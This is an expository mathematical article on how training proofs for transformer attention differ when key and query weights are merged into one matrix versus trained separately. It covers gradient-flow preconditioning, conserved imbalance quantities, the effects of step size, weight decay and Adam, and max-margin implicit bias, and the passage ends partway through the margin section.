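# Merged and separate key and query weights in proofs about training attention

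## What are key and query weights, and why do proofs merge them?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each stored as a vector of $d$ numbers. Its attention layers pass information between tokens. For each position in the text, an attention layer computes a weighted average of the tokens. How much each token counts in that average depends on the tokens themselves and on two trained matrices, the key weights and the query weights.

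People who prove theorems about how attention trains often replace the key and query matrices with a single matrix. It can compute everything the pair can and makes the proofs much easier. But gradient descent updates a single matrix differently from a product of two, so a theorem about the single matrix may not hold for the pair that real transformers train.

### How attention works

Take a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and one more vector $z$, the query. In self-attention the query is itself one of the tokens, the one whose position the layer is updating. The key matrix $K$ and the query matrix $Q$ each have $d$ rows and $m$ columns. They shorten the token and the query to $m$ numbers each, $K^\top x_t$ and $Q^\top z$, and the inner product of these two short vectors is the attention score:

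$$(K^\top x_t)^\top (Q^\top z) = x_t^\top K Q^\top z = x_t^\top W z, \qquad W = KQ^\top.$$

A function named softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$s_t = \frac{\exp(x_t^\top W z)}{\sum_{j} \exp(x_j^\top W z)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t s_t x_t.$$

Each such unit is an attention head, and $m$ is its head dimension. Real layers run several heads in parallel. They also multiply the tokens by a third matrix, the value weights, and divide the scores by $\sqrt{m}$. Proofs usually fold these extras into the other weights.

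A small case with $d = 2$ and $m = 1$ shows the steps. Let $K = (1, -1)^\top$ and $Q = (2, 0)^\top$, and let the query be $z = (1, 1)$, which is also the third token. Then $Q^\top z = 2$, and the rest follows:

| Token | $K^\top x$ | Attention score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = (1, 0)$ | 1 | 2 | 86.7% |
| $x_2 = (0, 1)$ | −1 | −2 | 1.6% |
| $x_3 = (1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 11.7% |

The output is the weighted average of the three tokens, about $(0.98, 0.13)$, which is close to $x_1$.

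### Many pairs, one product

The scores depend on $K$ and $Q$ only through $W$, so we can train the $d \times d$ matrix $W$ directly instead of its two factors. "Merged weights" means a matrix $W$ trained in this way, and "separate weights" (or factorized weights) means $K$ and $Q$ trained as two matrices.

If $m$ is at least $d$, the two versions can express exactly the same functions, because any $W$ can be written as $KQ^\top$ by setting $K = W$ and $Q = I$, the identity matrix, and filling any spare columns with zeros. If $m$ is smaller than $d$, the product $KQ^\top$ has rank at most $m$, so it cannot equal a matrix of higher rank. With $m = 1$, as in the example, no choice of $K$ and $Q$ gives $W = I$, so the head cannot score every token by its plain inner product with the query.

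Real heads are in this smaller regime, since a typical design sets $m$ to $d$ divided by the number of heads. With $d = 1024$ and $m = 64$, the key and query matrices have 131,072 entries in total, while a merged matrix would have 1,048,576. So for one realistic head, merging adds expressive power as well as convenience. Several heads together can sometimes make up the difference. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) show in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* that, without softmax, heads with $m = 1$ match merged heads in expressive power if there are at least as many $m = 1$ heads as input dimensions. Their argument adds up the products from different heads, which softmax does not generally allow.

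Many pairs of $K$ and $Q$ give the same $W$. Multiplying $K$ by 10 and dividing $Q$ by 10 changes nothing in the table. More generally, for any invertible $m \times m$ matrix $A$, the pair $KA$ and $Q(A^{-1})^\top$ has the same product as $K$ and $Q$. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, cite a theorem that, outside a negligible set of weights, two attention layers that compute the same function differ only by such matrices $A$, by corresponding changes to the value weights, and by the order of the heads. For $m = 64$, $K$ and $Q$ can move in $64^2 = 4096$ directions without changing what the head computes.

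Many current language models use rotary position encoding, which inserts a rotation $R$ between the key and query factors, so the score becomes $x^\top K R\, Q^\top z$. The rotation depends on how far apart the two tokens are, so the product $KRQ^\top$ does too, and in general no single merged matrix $W$ reproduces all the scores. The rotation also prevents most of the matrices $A$ from cancelling. Tran and colleagues prove that the ones that still cancel consist of $2 \times 2$ blocks that each rotate and rescale. For $m = 64$, this leaves 64 free parameters instead of 4096. Most training proofs leave out rotary encoding.

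### The model that the proofs study

Much of the theory uses a very small transformer. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, set it out as follows. There are $n$ training examples, each with a sequence of tokens $X_i$ (one token per row), a query $z_i$ and a label $Y_i$ that is either $+1$ or $-1$. A single attention head averages the tokens, and a fixed vector $v$, the output head, turns the average into a number. The training loss is

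$$\mathcal{L}(W) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(Y_i \cdot v^\top X_i^\top\, \mathrm{softmax}(X_i W z_i)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a decreasing function such as the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-u})$ or the exponential loss $e^{-u}$. For separate weights, put $KQ^\top$ in place of $W$ and write the loss as $\mathcal{L}(K, Q)$. The vector $v$ stays frozen for a reason. A trainable head could drive the loss down on its own, and the result would reveal little about attention.

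With $v$ fixed, each token has a token value $\gamma_{it} = Y_i\, v^\top x_{it}$, which measures how much it helps the correct prediction. The optimal token of a sequence is the one with the highest token value. (The papers call this the "token score", which is easy to confuse with the attention score.) In the example, if $v = (1, -0.5)$ and the label is $+1$, the token values are 1, −0.5 and 0.5, so $x_1$ is optimal. If the label is $-1$, all three values change sign and $x_2$ becomes optimal, though the weights in the table give it less than 2% of the attention. Token values come from the data and the head, while attention scores come from $W$, so training has to adjust $W$ to give high attention scores to tokens with high values.

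The quantity inside the loss is a weighted average of token values. Softmax gives every token a positive weight, so this average always stays below the value of the optimal token. In the example with label $+1$, it is about 0.92. Multiplying $W$ by 5 raises the optimal token's share of attention from 86.7% to 99.995%, and scaling $W$ up further raises it more. If some $W$ scores every optimal token above the other tokens in its input, the loss approaches its lower limit only as the weights grow without bound.

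The theorems are about the direction of $W$, meaning the proportions between its entries, because only these can converge when $W$ grows forever. Usually many directions give the optimal tokens the highest scores and drive the loss to the same limit, but the training method favours one of them. This preference for one solution among many that fit the data equally well is called the method's implicit bias.

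Theorists often analyze training under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Merged weights then follow the differential equation $\dot W = -\nabla \mathcal{L}(W)$, while separate weights follow $\dot K = -\nabla_K \mathcal{L}(K, Q)$ and $\dot Q = -\nabla_Q \mathcal{L}(K, Q)$.

To describe the preferred direction one needs a measure of a matrix's size, and two of them matter here. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The nuclear norm $\|W\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions. The $W$ of the example,

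$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

has rank 1 and a single nonzero singular value, $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$, so both norms equal 2.83. The matrix $2I$ has the same Frobenius norm, but its nuclear norm is 4, because it stretches in two directions. A method that keeps the nuclear norm small therefore leans towards low rank, and that is roughly the bias of separate weights, where merged weights favour a small Frobenius norm.

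### What a proof gains from merging

The score $x^\top W z$ is linear in $W$. A requirement such as "the optimal token must score at least 1 above every other token" is therefore a set of linear inequalities, and finding the smallest $W$ that meets them is a convex problem with well-understood solutions. The same requirement is quadratic in $K$ and $Q$, and the problem is no longer convex. If $(K, Q)$ satisfies the inequalities, so does $(-K, -Q)$, because the two pairs have the same product, but their midpoint is the zero pair, which gives every token a score of 0. Merging removes the difficulty of multiplying two unknowns, though it does not make the training loss convex, since the softmax remains.

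Step sizes are easier to control as well. The usual proof that gradient descent lowers the loss at each step needs a bound on how fast the gradient can change, a smoothness constant. For merged weights Tarzanagh and colleagues obtain

$$L_W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|v\|\,\|z_i\|^2\,\|X_i\|^3\,\big(M_0\|v\|\,\|X_i\| + 3M_1\big),$$

where $M_0$ and $M_1$ depend only on the loss function. The current weights appear nowhere in it. Any fixed step of at most $1/L_W$ is safe from start to finish.

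For separate weights the chain rule brings the other matrix in. Write $G$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, taken at $W = KQ^\top$. Then

$$\nabla_K \mathcal{L} = GQ, \qquad \nabla_Q \mathcal{L} = G^\top K.$$

If $Q$ is fixed and $K$ changes slightly, the change in $W$ is the change in $K$ multiplied by $Q$. The resulting change in $G$ is multiplied by $Q$ again in the gradient for $K$, so the smoothness constant for $K$ is $L_W\|Q\|^2$. (The lemma in the paper omits one factor of $\|Q\|$, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) The constant for $Q$ grows with $\|K\|$ in the same way. Since the product has to grow without bound for the loss to approach its limit, at least one of these constants does too, so this argument can't show that any fixed step size is safe. Training may still work well, because the true curvature can shrink as the softmax saturates, but a proof with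 separate weights has to show this, while a proof with merged weights does not.

Merging also lets training start from zero. If $K$ and $Q$ are both zero, both gradients above are zero whatever the data, so training never starts. The merged gradient at $W = 0$ is $G$, which is generally nonzero. In the example with label $+1$, each token gets a third of the attention at $W = 0$, and one gradient step ranks the tokens by attention score in the order of their token values: $x_1$, then $x_3$, then $x_2$. Under extra assumptions on the tokens (for instance, that all the non-optimal tokens in a sequence have equal value), Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that the merged loss has no stationary point, meaning no $W$ at which the gradient vanishes. One of their convergence theorems starts gradient descent at $W = 0$, which would not work with separate weights if $K$ and $Q$ both started at zero.

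The last of these gains depends on freezing the output head. Zhang and colleagues train the value weights along with the merged matrix, so the model again contains a product of two unknowns, and zero is again a stationary point.

### How common merging is

Zhang and colleagues say that merging the key and query weights is widely used in theoretical studies of transformers, and they list 20 papers from 2023 to 2025 that do it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent*, call it a common assumption that simplifies the analysis but is unrealistic in practice, and they train $K$ and $Q$ separately.

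Recent proofs still merge the key and query weights. In *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought*, Wu and Cao (2026) prove that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to classify a point by a vote among its nearest neighbours, found one at a time. They merge the weights, which they call their model's most notable departure from practical ones, and attribute such simplifications to the limits of their theoretical framework. In *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026) prove convergence for softmax attention networks of any depth, with all layers trained at once. They also merge the weights, though they mention the finding that merged and separate weights can learn along very different paths.

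These papers merge the matrices deliberately and say so, and several of the problems were hard enough without a second matrix. The justification that merging leaves expressive power intact is also correct when $m$ is at least $d$. But expressive power concerns which functions the weights can represent, and these theorems are about which function training finds. Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, note that training $K$ and $Q$ separately does not change what the model can express but leads to significantly different training dynamics.

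Multiplying $K$ by 10 and dividing $Q$ by 10, as in the earlier example, leaves the function, $W$ and the merged gradient $G$ unchanged. But it makes $\nabla_K \mathcal{L} = GQ$ ten times smaller and $\nabla_Q \mathcal{L} = G^\top K$ ten times larger. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) also derives this opposite scaling for standard multi-head attention. For a given step size, the next step of merged gradient descent depends only on $W$, while with separate weights it depends on which of the many pairs $(K, Q)$ produces that $W$. Merged and separate weights can therefore train differently even though they have equal expressive power, so a theorem proved on merged weights leaves open how much of it still holds when $K$ and $Q$ train separately.

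## How does training separate weights move their product?

Comparing merged and separate training requires knowing how the product $W = KQ^\top$ moves when gradient descent updates $K$ and $Q$. The chain rule gives this movement exactly for any loss.

### The motion of the product

As before, $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, taken at the current product. Under gradient flow, merged weights follow $\dot W = -G$. Separate weights follow $\dot K = -GQ$ and $\dot Q = -G^\top K$, so by the product rule

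$$\dot W = \dot K Q^\top + K \dot Q^\top = -\big(G\,QQ^\top + KK^\top G\big).$$

The first term comes from the key weights moving and the second from the query weights moving. The loss still falls, at the rate $\|GQ\|_F^2 + \|K^\top G\|_F^2$, but $W$ no longer moves in the direction of steepest descent.

The three-token example, with $K = (1,-1)^\top$, $Q = (2,0)^\top$, $v = (1,-0.5)$ and label $+1$, shows how far the directions can differ. Up to a common positive factor from the loss function, the two velocities are

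$$\dot W_{\text{merged}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.023 & 0.023 \\ -0.071 & -0.071 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \dot W_{\text{separate}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.184 & 0.094 \\ -0.380 & -0.094 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Merged training changes both columns equally, because the query $(1,1)$ has two equal entries. Separate training changes the first column two to four times as much as the second, because $Q$ has a nonzero entry only in the first coordinate.

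Multiplying $K$ by 10 and dividing $Q$ by 10, as before, changes only the separate velocity, which becomes roughly

$$9.4\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both columns are now parallel to $K$. The large key weights hardly move, and nearly all the change in $W$ comes from the small query weights.

### What gradient flow conserves

The relative size of $K$ and $Q$ clearly matters, and gradient flow can't change it freely. Define the imbalance

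$$C = K^\top K - Q^\top Q,$$

a symmetric $m \times m$ matrix. Differentiating each term gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}K^\top K = \dot K^\top K + K^\top \dot K = -Q^\top G^\top K - K^\top G Q,$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}Q^\top Q = \dot Q^\top Q + Q^\top \dot Q = -K^\top G Q - Q^\top G^\top K.$$

The right-hand sides are equal, so $C$ stays constant. Its diagonal entries are the differences between the squared lengths of matching columns of $K$ and $Q$, and its other entries are the differences between the inner products of matching pairs of columns. In the example, $C = 2 - 4 = -2$ before the rescaling and $C = 200 - 0.04 = 199.96$ after it. Under gradient flow, $C$ stays at its initial value throughout training in both versions.

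The proof assumes only one thing about the loss, which is that $K$ and $Q$ enter it through their product. It therefore holds with or without softmax, for any number of layers, and regardless of the rest of the network.

For $m = 64$, the imbalance contains $64 \cdot 65/2 = 2080$ separate numbers, while $K$ and $Q$ can move in 4096 independent directions without changing the head's function. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) explains that a symmetry yields a conserved quantity here only if the small displacements it produces are the gradient of some function, whereas Noether's theorem in physics ties every continuous symmetry to a conserved quantity. Stretching the columns of $K$ while shrinking those of $Q$ meets this condition, but rotating both by the same amount does not. The 4096 directions consist of 2080 independent stretches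 and 2016 independent rotations.

### Balanced weights and the preconditioner

Suppose that $C = 0$ at the start, so that $K^\top K = Q^\top Q$. This condition is called balancedness, and gradient flow preserves it. It also lets us eliminate $K$ and $Q$ from the motion of $W$, since

$$WW^\top = K\,Q^\top Q\,K^\top = K\,K^\top K\,K^\top = (KK^\top)^2.$$

$KK^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues, so it is the matrix square root $(WW^\top)^{1/2}$. In the same way $QQ^\top = (W^\top W)^{1/2}$, and the velocity becomes

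$$\dot W = -\big(G\,(W^\top W)^{1/2} + (WW^\top)^{1/2}\,G\big).$$

The right-hand side depends only on $W$. Training separate weights from a balanced start is therefore the same as training merged weights with a preconditioner, a linear map that transforms the gradient before it is used to update the weights.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, prove this for one attention layer, building on the theory of deep linear networks. They state it first for the value and output weights: their Lemma 1 is the preservation of balancedness and their Lemma 2 the preconditioned flow. Their appendix repeats both for the key and query weights. (Some of its flow equations lack a minus sign, which affects neither result.) They write the preconditioner as

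$$\Omega(W) = (W^\top W)^{1/2} \otimes I + I \otimes (WW^\top)^{1/2},$$

where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product and $\Omega(W)$ acts on the entries of $G$ stacked into one long vector.

The singular value decomposition $W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$ makes the effect easier to see. The part of the gradient that links $u_i$ to $v_j$ is the number $u_i^\top G v_j$, and

$$u_i^\top \dot W v_j = -(\sigma_i + \sigma_j)\, u_i^\top G v_j.$$

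Setting $i = j$ gives the motion of the singular values:

$$\dot\sigma_i = -2\sigma_i\, u_i^\top G v_i, \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \dot\sigma_i = -\,u_i^\top G v_i \ \text{ for merged weights.}$$

So under separate training, larger singular values grow faster, in proportion to their size. Suppose two directions have singular values 1 and 0.01, and the loss gradient pushes both equally, with $u_i^\top G v_i = -1$. After one unit of time, merged training has raised them to 2 and 1.01, within a factor of two of each other. Separate training has multiplied both by $e^2$, to 7.39 and 0.074, so the first is still 100 times as large. A singular value of exactly zero never grows under separate training. The bias of separate weights toward low rank starts with this proportional growth.

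Doubling $W$ doubles $\Omega(W)$. Vashisht and Ramaswamy infer that merged training with a learning rate that rises over time closely approximates separate training. This approximation captures the overall speed, but it is exact only when all the singular values are equal, since $\Omega(W)$ then multiplies every part of the gradient by the same number. With singular values of 1 and 0.01, a single learning rate can match only one of the two directions. In their experiments, the choice between merged and separate weights changes where a model attends, which would be hard to explain if only the overall speed differed.

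### The scalar case

With $d = m = 1$ the weights are two numbers, $k$ and $q$, and their product is $w = kq$. Write $g$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ and $c = k^2 - q^2$ for the imbalance. The general formula reduces to $\dot w = -(k^2 + q^2)\,g$, and

$$(k^2+q^2)^2 = (k^2-q^2)^2 + 4k^2q^2 = c^2 + 4w^2.$$

Therefore

$$\dot w = -\sqrt{c^2 + 4w^2}\;g.$$

When $|w|$ is much smaller than $|c|/2$, the factor in front of $g$ is close to the constant $|c|$, so separate training behaves like merged training with the learning rate multiplied by $|c|$. When $|w|$ is much larger than $|c|/2$, the factor is close to $2|w|$, as it is for balanced weights. The table compares the cases for a constant pull $g = -1$.

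| Weights | Speed at $w = 0.001$ | Speed at $w = 1$ | Time from 0.001 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, $c = 0$ | 0.002 | 2.0 | 3.45 |
| Separate, $c = 0.1$ | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.83 |
| Separate, $c = 1$ | 1 | 2.2 | 0.72 |
| Separate, $c = 10$ | 10 | 10.2 | 0.10 |
| Merged | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Balanced weights stay near zero for most of training. An imbalance of only 0.1 nearly halves the total training time because it sets a minimum speed.

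When $c = 0$, there is also a barrier at $w = 0$. The speed falls to zero there, so a balanced product that starts negative can approach zero but can't become positive, even if the loss has its minimum at $w = 1$. Any nonzero imbalance removes the barrier. If $c$ is positive, for instance, $q$ can pass through zero while $k$ stays away from it.

The imbalance also determines how training divides the final product between its factors. If $k$ and $q$ start positive and $w$ converges to a target $\alpha > 0$, Nguyen and Montúfar show that

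$$k^2 = \frac{c + \sqrt{c^2 + 4\alpha^2}}{2}.$$

For $\alpha = 1$ and $c = 0$, both weights end at 1. For $c = 10$, $k$ ends near 3.18 and $q$ near 0.31. The product is 1 in both cases, so the attention scores are the same.

### Imbalance in a full head

The scalar formula carries over to matrices when $m = d$ and the imbalance is a multiple of the identity, $C = cI$. The factor $\sigma_i + \sigma_j$ then becomes

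$$\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{c^2+4\sigma_i^2} + \sqrt{c^2+4\sigma_j^2}\Big),$$

which is close to $|c|$ for every pair of directions when $|c|$ is large. Separate training again resembles merged training at a fixed rate.

In realistic heads, $m$ is smaller than $d$, and the resemblance is only partial. If $K$ is much larger than $Q$, the term $KK^\top G$ dominates the velocity, and $KK^\top$ removes every part of $G$ outside the $m$-dimensional span of $K$'s columns. With $d = 1024$ and $m = 64$, gradient flow then adjusts $W$ within a 64-dimensional subspace on the key side, and this subspace barely moves from its initialization. In the rescaled example, a small case of this, the velocity is the merged velocity projected onto the direction of $K$ and multiplied by 200.

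For a general imbalance, $W$ does not determine its own velocity, and even $W$ and $C$ together do not always determine it. Nguyen and Montúfar study a $2 \times 2$ problem in which the product must reach $\alpha I$. The initial imbalance determines the final singular values of both factors, but it leaves an orthogonal matrix free, so it does not fix the directions along which $KK^\top$ is large. Theorists often assume the balanced case because it avoids this complication.

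Random initialization does not satisfy that assumption exactly. When the entries of $K$ and $Q$ are drawn independently with variance $1/d$, for $d = 1024$ and $m = 64$, their Frobenius norms typically agree to within 1%. Yet $\|C\|_F$ is about a third of $\|K^\top K\|_F$, because the inner products between columns of $K$ differ from those between columns of $Q$. Two matrices can thus have nearly equal norms without being balanced. A small initialization helps because dividing all the starting weights by 10 divides $C$ by 100, and gradient flow keeps $C$ at that size while the weights grow.

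### Conservation laws in full attention layers

The short proof above shows that gradient flow conserves $C$. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, determine whether it conserves anything else about $K$ and $Q$ in a layer with one head and inputs of at least three tokens. Near any typical setting of the weights, every quantity that gradient flow conserves on all datasets is a function of $K^\top K - Q^\top Q$ and of the matching difference for the value and output weights. This remains true with a skip connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. They also show that placing such a layer in a deep transformer without normalization creates no new conserved quantity that depends only on that layer's weights.

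For several heads, they proved that each head conserves its own imbalance but left open whether the list was complete. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, took up that question with a different method, which extends the model to complex inputs and compares the points where its terms become infinite. Nguyen and Montúfar found a missing step at the end of that argument: it does not show that every solution of the resulting equations is locally a function of the known laws. They supply a proof of their own. It also covers grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design in which several query matrices share one key matrix. There the conserved matrix is

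$$\sum_i Q_i^\top Q_i - K^\top K,$$

with the sum over the query matrices in the group. Gradient flow can therefore shift weight from one query head to another, as long as the total keeps pace with the shared keys.

Rotary position encoding removes most of the conservation laws. Its rotation acts on the columns of $K$ and $Q$ in pairs, and Tran and colleagues find that only the difference of squared norms, $\|K^{(j)}\|_F^2 - \|Q^{(j)}\|_F^2$, is conserved for each pair $j$. For $m = 64$ this leaves 32 conserved quantities, down from 2080. Gradient flow no longer has to preserve $K^\top K = Q^\top Q$, and the balanced formula does not apply because there is no single product $W$. If $K^{(j)}$ and $Q^{(j)}$ start with equal norms, however, their norms stay equal.

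### Finite steps

Real training takes steps of some size $\eta$. Inserting one step of gradient descent into the definition of $C$ gives

$$C_{\text{new}} = C + \eta^2\big(Q^\top G^\top G Q - K^\top G G^\top K\big).$$

The terms of order $\eta$ cancel, as they do under gradient flow. They also cancel in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, because the conservation law holds for any dataset, including a single batch. The law therefore breaks because of the step size, since sampling noise alone would preserve it.

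In the scalar case the formula becomes $c_{\text{new}} = c\,(1 - \eta^2 g^2)$, so small steps slowly shrink the imbalance, and weights that start balanced stay balanced. Matrix weights may not stay balanced, because the two terms in the bracket can differ even when $C = 0$.

Marcotte and colleagues prove a general result that if the gradients stay bounded on average, the expected drift after $n$ steps is at most a constant times $\eta^2 n$. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps, which covers the same stretch of gradient flow, therefore halves the bound. They note that the condition on the gradients can fail in deep networks, so they also tested the prediction. In a transformer they trained with SGD to classify film reviews, the drift in the first head of the first layer grew with the square of the step size, as predicted.

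Nguyen and Montúfar ran a longer test on a language model that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. The model has six layers of six heads, and the second and fifth use grouped-query attention, with three groups of two query heads. They trained it from scratch for 20,000 updates of plain SGD at a constant learning rate of 0.01, and turned off weight decay, dropout and gradient clipping so that only the step size could break conservation. As a control, they tracked the sum $K^\top K + Q^\top Q$, which no conservation law covers, and divided the changes in both the sum and the difference by the same initial size. Training and validation loss both fell substantially, and the model learned to produce recognizable words laid out as dialogue.

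The key-query differences drifted much less than the sums throughout the run. For the value and output weights in the second and third layers, the differences drifted less than the sums only for about the first 5,000 updates. The $\eta^2$ term gives reason to expect deterioration late in training. Gradients from single batches do not vanish when the average gradient does, so the errors can keep accumulating after the loss levels off.

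Tran and colleagues tested more kinds of model, with ten random seeds for each setting. They report drift proportional to $\eta^2 n$ in image classifiers and in language models with rotary encoding. They trained the language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for 15,000 steps at learning rates of at most 0.00001. Steps times learning rate was therefore at most 0.15, compared with 200 in the Shakespeare run. Conservation over such a short stretch of gradient flow is weak evidence about a full training run, although the unprotected sums did move more than the conserved differences.

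### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step. On separate weights it acts as a penalty on the nuclear norm of $W$, but its effect on the imbalance is simpler. With decay strength $\lambda$ the flow becomes $\dot K = -GQ - \lambda K$ and $\dot Q = -G^\top K - \lambda Q$. The gradient terms cancel as before, which leaves

$$\dot C = -2\lambda C, \qquad C(t) = e^{-2\lambda t}\,C(0).$$

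The imbalance decays exponentially whatever the data. For gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and $\lambda = 0.01$, it halves about every 3,500 steps. More generally, Marcotte and colleagues prove that every law that holds without weight decay has a counterpart with weight decay, in which the weights are first scaled back up by the accumulated decay.

Weight decay moves separate weights towards the balanced case, where the preconditioner formula is exact. If training converges, it converges to balanced weights, because with $\lambda > 0$ every stationary point satisfies $K^\top K = Q^\top Q$. A short run with weak decay can still end long before the imbalance disappears.

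### Adam

Most transformers are trained with Adam or a variant of it. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so all weights move at a similar pace whatever the size of their gradients. The conservation law depends on the differences in gradient size that this division removes. In the rescaled example, gradient descent keeps $C$ constant by moving the small query weights much faster than the large key weights. Adam moves both at about the same pace, so it generally doesn't keep $C$ constant.

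Marcotte and colleagues study a simplified version without the running averages, in which each weight moves at unit speed against the sign of its gradient. In the scalar case they find one conserved quantity, $|k| - |q|$. The old imbalance is then no longer constant, because

$$c = k^2 - q^2 = (|k| - |q|)(|k| + |q|)$$

grows with the weights. Starting from $k = 2$ and $q = 1$, sign descent can reach $k = 10$ and $q = 9$, which raises $c$ from 3 to 19. Gradient flow would keep $c = 3$, so at $q = 9$ it would have $k \approx 9.17$. For anything larger than the scalar case, including an attention layer, their numerical search found no conserved quantity at all.

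The speed of the product changes too. With $a = |k| - |q|$, scalar sign descent gives

$$\dot w = -\sqrt{a^2 + 4|w|}\;\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

For equal weights, the speed near zero is $2\sqrt{|w|}$ instead of $2|w|$, which is much faster when $w$ is small. Growing from 0.001 to 1 takes 0.97 units of time, about the same as for a merged weight under sign descent. The long delay in the first row of the table therefore comes from gradient descent on a balanced product, and a proof about that delay does not automatically apply to Adam.

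There are fewer direct measurements with Adam than with SGD. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) compares SGD with AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay, by tracking the singular values of the key and query weights and how far their imbalance moves from its starting value. The singular-value measure stays stable under SGD but behaves very differently under AdamW. The conserved quantities drift somewhat under SGD as well, which the paper attributes to the finite learning rate, consistent with the $\eta^2$ formula.

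Another run in the same paper rebalances the weights at intervals during AdamW training. This doesn't change the function, because the decomposition $W = U\Sigma V^\top$ gives balanced weights $K = U\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $Q = V\Sigma^{1/2}$ with the same product. With rebalancing, the trace of the deviation looks much more like that of plain SGD, and rebalancing does not make training worse. It could be used to make the balanced theory apply more closely under AdamW, but the steps between corrections would still be Adam's, so the preconditioned gradient flow would not describe them.

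Published models provide rougher evidence. *Same Function, Different Gradients* compares the norms of the key and query weights in eight public text encoders and image models and finds only mild differences. In a fine-tuning test with 72 heads, the larger norm exceeds the smaller by 1.5% in the median head and 18.7% in the most uneven one, and fine-tuning leaves these figures unchanged to three decimal places. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) reports a largest log-ratio of 0.221 for the key and query weights of GPT-2 small. The value and output weights are less even, at 0.931. If the logarithms are natural, these ratios are factors of about 1.25 and 2.5.

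The mild imbalance is consistent with the conservation law, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* says, but other causes would also produce it. Key and query matrices usually start at the same scale, Adam moves their entries at similar speeds, and weight decay shrinks both. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* points out that one can't tell how much imbalance arose during GPT-2's training without the initial norms. Norms are also a coarse measure, since random matrices with almost equal norms can be far from balanced. Testing whether the preconditioner formula fits a trained model would require comparing the full matrices $K^\top K$ and $Q^\top Q$.

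## Why does merging change which max-margin solution is favoured?

The velocity formulas describe how $W$ moves from one moment to the next, but they don't establish which direction it approaches after long training. An easier version of that question is which weights have the lowest loss among all those up to a given size, and where they point as the size limit rises. Size is the sum of the squares of the trained numbers. These are the entries of $W$ in merged training and the entries of $K$ and $Q$ in separate training, so the two give different answers.

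### Why only the direction counts

As the first section explained, the loss approaches its lower limit only as the weights grow without bound, provided some $W$ ranks every optimal token first. With a single optimal token per sequence, at index $\mathrm{opt}_i$, Tarzanagh and colleagues show that this limit is

$$\mathcal{L}_\star = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\gamma_{i,\mathrm{opt}_i}).$$

Every direction that ranks the optimal tokens first leads there, but some get there faster than others. Call the smallest score gap the margin:

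$$\mu(W) = \min_{i,\; t \neq \mathrm{opt}_i} (x_{i,\mathrm{opt}_i} - x_{it})^\top W z_i.$$

At scale $R$, a token that trails by the margin gets about $e^{-R\mu(W)}$ times the attention of the optimal token. If two matrices have the same norm but margins of 1 and 1.1, then at $R = 100$ the matrix with margin 1 gives the next-highest-scoring token about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as much attention as the other does. For large weights, the smallest gap almost completely determines the loss, so the best direction is the one with the largest margin relative to its norm. Scaling $W$ scales its margin and norm equally, so finding this direction is equivalent to fixing the margin at 1 and finding the $W$ with the smallest norm.

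The exponential here comes from softmax. Gradient descent also favours large margins in logistic regression, but there the exponential tail of the loss is responsible. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, points out that attention does not require such a tail, and its results cover even the linear loss $\ell(u) = -u$. Token values determine which token is optimal, but otherwise they only multiply the remaining loss by constants, which the exponential outweighs.

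### The two margin problems

For merged weights, the problem is

$$\min_W \|W\|_F \quad\text{subject to}\quad (x_{i,\mathrm{opt}_i} - x_{it})^\top W z_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and } t \ne \mathrm{opt}_i.$$

This is a support vector machine, the classical method for separating two groups of points by the widest possible gap, except that it separates tokens within a sequence. For separate weights, the constraints stay the same, with $KQ^\top$ in place of $W$, and the quantity to minimize becomes $\tfrac12(\|K\|_F^2 + \|Q\|_F^2)$. Tarzanagh and colleagues rewrite that second problem in terms of $W$ alone:

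$$\min_{\mathrm{rank}(W) \le m} \|W\|_* \quad\text{subject to the same constraints.}$$

The squared Frobenius norm is strictly convex, so the Frobenius problem has at most one solution, whereas the nuclear problem can have several.

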